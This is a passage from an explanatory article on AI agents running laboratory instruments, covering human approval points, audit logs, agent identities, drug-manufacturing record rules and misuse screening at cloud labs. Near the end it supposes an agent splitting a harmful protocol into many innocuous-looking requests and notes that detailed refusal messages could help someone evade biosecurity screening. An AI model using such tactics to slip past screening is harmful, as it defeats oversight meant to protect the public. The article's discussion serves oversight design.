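Random order is a weak baseline, though. A chemist who measured the largest amount of each oxidant first would have reached the best well in six injections or fewer. That rule is easy to pick in hindsight, and the agent also had to rank the oxidants, which it did correctly in every campaign with at least 12 injections. But the result doesn't show that an agent beats a simple schedule or a conventional optimisation algorithm, and Liu and colleagues leave those comparisons to later work.

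The limit also seems to have changed how the agent searched. When it could measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st injection. There was only one such run, but it suggests that the person who sets the limit should also say whether speed or full coverage matters more.

### Which decisions should return to a person?

Approving every step interrupts the researcher and delays the work. If each injection had needed approval, the researcher would have had to respond 20 times during the campaign, and the instrument would have been idle for most of the eight-hour gap.

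A person who approves many similar requests can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company where an AI tool classified the risk of manufacturing problems and the quality team approved each classification. Each one looked plausible, but a review of several months of results showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one packaging site as high risk. Its training data came from a different kind of site, and it was looking for words such as "sterile" that the packaging site didn't use.

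It therefore makes sense to ask for fewer approvals and to review results in batches. The decisions that most need a person are the ones where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would affect everything that follows:

- starting a campaign, or changing its limits
- using up a rare sample
- taking an action that could injure someone or that the laboratory can't undo
- continuing after repeated failures or contradictory readings
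- accepting a surprising result as the basis for the next experiments

Ordinary code should trigger these requests where it can, because an agent may not realise that it is stuck. The agent with the jammed microscope motor, for example, kept commanding longer moves. A rule that paused the run after two moves with no visible change would not have depended on the agent's judgement. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work and calls a person.

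The request also has to be something a person can judge, such as "Inject 0.2 µL from well E4 using the approved method" rather than "click at (412, 305)". When an agent works through the screen, a person should approve the procedure and its values instead of individual clicks.

### The records each route leaves

After a bad result, someone has to work out what the agent did. The two routes leave different evidence:

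| | Programmatic interface | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The function's name and its parameters | A click position or key presses |
| Response | A returned value or an error | The next screenshot |
| Other settings | Only those the wrapper reports | Any that were visible at the time |
| Identity | The agent's own, if the laboratory gives it one | Often that of the person whose login was open |

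Suppose a chromatogram has peaks ten times too large because the injection volume was 2 µL instead of 0.2 µL. A chemist can search a log of structured calls for the volume and find the call that set it. With a log of clicks, the chemist has to find a screenshot that shows the right field, read a small decimal point and check that nothing changed before the run began.

The Toronto system logs each call with its input, result and time, and attributes actions on records to both the agent and the researcher who owns the room. But the log doesn't cover the work people did by hand. For example, the agent flagged two wells that gave no usable data as possible failed sample transfers. A person had made those transfers, so the log can't show what went wrong. Liu and colleagues plan a single log that also includes sample preparation and human interventions.

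Structured calls also make an experiment easier to repeat. A laboratory can rerun the same calls with the same values, whereas recorded clicks may fail if a window has moved. Giving the agent the original goal again is less reliable, because it may choose different steps. The calls may still leave out something important, such as the bandwidth setting on the Cary spectrophotometer, which a screenshot of the Setup window would show. A laboratory using an API should therefore save the instrument's full configuration and the versions of the software and the model with the data.

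A useful log for an agent that works through the screen would record, for each click, the intended field, the intended value and the value the program displayed afterwards. A typed function that does the clicking could record all of this automatically.

Sharing a login with an agent can confuse the records on either route, but the problem is easier to overlook when the agent works through the screen. If an agent takes over a computer where a chemist has already logged in, the manufacturer's software will record the agent's actions under the chemist's name. The Australian government's Information security manual, in *Guidelines for system access* (2026), says each AI agent should have a unique identity, separate from staff accounts and from other agents. It also calls for a register of each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. These are general cybersecurity guidelines,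 but a laboratory could apply them by creating a separate instrument account for the agent. If the software allows only one account, the laboratory could at least log when the agent was in control.

### What the rules require

Most research laboratories can choose what records to keep. Laboratories that produce evidence for medicines regulators have less freedom.

eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) is the US government's online text of 21 CFR Part 11. It covers electronic records that the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require, and electronic records that companies submit to the agency under the main US drug and public health laws. A university's search for a new dye would normally fall outside it, but the test results that a drug manufacturer has to keep would not.

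Part 11 requires three kinds of control that matter here:

- **Access:** only authorised individuals may use the system, and the software must check their authority to perform an operation or alter a record.
- **Audit trails:** the system must automatically record the date and time of operator entries and of actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier information.
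- **Attribution:** an electronic signature must be unique to one individual, and only its owner may use it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

The text doesn't mention AI agents, but it seems to rule out letting an agent sign with a chemist's electronic signature. It is less explicit about an agent that only works under the chemist's login, though the audit trail would then wrongly attribute the agent's entries to the chemist.

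The FDA uses discretion in enforcing some provisions of Part 11, including some on audit trails, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide updated in August 2026. The other regulations that require the records still apply in full.

The European Union is revising the equivalent guidance in its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for medicines. Annex 11, on computerised systems, dates from 2011 and still applies, according to the software company Scilife. From July to October 2025, the EU consulted on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22, on AI. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency, sets a target of the end of 2026 for giving the European Commission the final texts. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, so its wording could change.

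PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the draft revision from an international network of medicines inspectorates, would require every user to have a unique and personal account. It calls shared accounts "a violation of data integrity" unless they are read-only. Several other clauses bear on the choice of route:

- Where people enter critical data manually, the system should check that the values are plausible.
- Critical data should move between systems through validated interfaces where possible, instead of manual transcription.
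- Only users with suitable privileges should acknowledge a critical alarm, and they should add a comment explaining why.

The last clause would make it hard to justify an agent that dismisses warnings by clicking OK. The analysis *Annex 11 Draft* adds that the revision has a new section on managing audit trails, which the 2011 version doesn't cover in detail.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* is much more restrictive. It says that large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other GMP work, a qualified person would have to make sure the model's output suits its purpose. If a company tests a model less because a person checks its output, the draft says the company should monitor that person's performance and keep records of the checks.

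As drafted, this would probably stop an agent from deciding how to run a test of whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale. It wouldn't affect early drug research, because the annex covers only manufacturing. It also might not exclude an ordinary script written by an agent. Such a script can give the same output for the same input, so a company could presumably validate it like other software.

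Machinery law covers physical safety, not record-keeping. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals the Machinery Directive, exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exemption could cover a rig built for a single study, but probably not a mass-produced robot arm, even if a laboratory uses it only for research. A permanent self-driving laboratory might fail the "temporary" condition.

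A laboratory that joins several machines to work as a whole may also count as the manufacturer of the combined system, because the definition includes people who build machinery for their own use. A software change can count as a "substantial modification" if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates or increases a hazard that requires certain extra protection. Adding an agent wouldn't automatically meet that test, but giving it control over a robot's speed or path might.

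### Screening against misuse

The controls in the Toronto system prevent an agent from exceeding its permissions, but they don't check whether the experiment is dangerous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before a person approves a campaign.

Deliberate misuse is a particular concern for cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers who may never visit. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a US government definition of them as highly automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely "by specifying experimental protocols via software". The post argues that people have exaggerated both the number of cloud labs and the current risk.

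A cloud laboratory can screen both its customers, for example by verifying their identity, institution and purpose, and the experiments they request. There seems to be little public information about how thoroughly individual companies do either. Mathew says in *OmnyraCloud* that existing tools for screening experiments mainly check whether a DNA sequence encodes something dangerous. They could miss a harmful procedure that involves no synthetic DNA and consists of steps that look harmless individually. Mathew's prototype uses a language model to assess the whole protocol. The project is at an early stage, so it is better evidence that this gap exists than that a language model can close it.

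Agent access could weaken both kinds of screening. A laboratory that verified a customer when they opened an account might not know who is instructing the customer's agent months later. New customers also tend to need help from staff to set up their work, which gives the staff a chance to ask questions. An agent that can prepare a valid protocol by itself could make that conversation unnecessary. It could also submit many small requests whose common purpose is hard to see.

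A laboratory could link every agent to a verified person, screen each customer's requests together, and have a specialist review the ones that raise concern. It should also be careful with error messages, because a detailed explanation of a biosecurity refusal could help someone rewrite the request to avoid detection.

Programmatic access makes supervision easier because the laboratory receives a structured protocol that it can review before anything runs. If a customer's agent operates an instrument remotely through its screen, the laboratory may see the experiment only one click at a time. It could require the customer to submit a full protocol first, but it would then have to check that the agent followed it.
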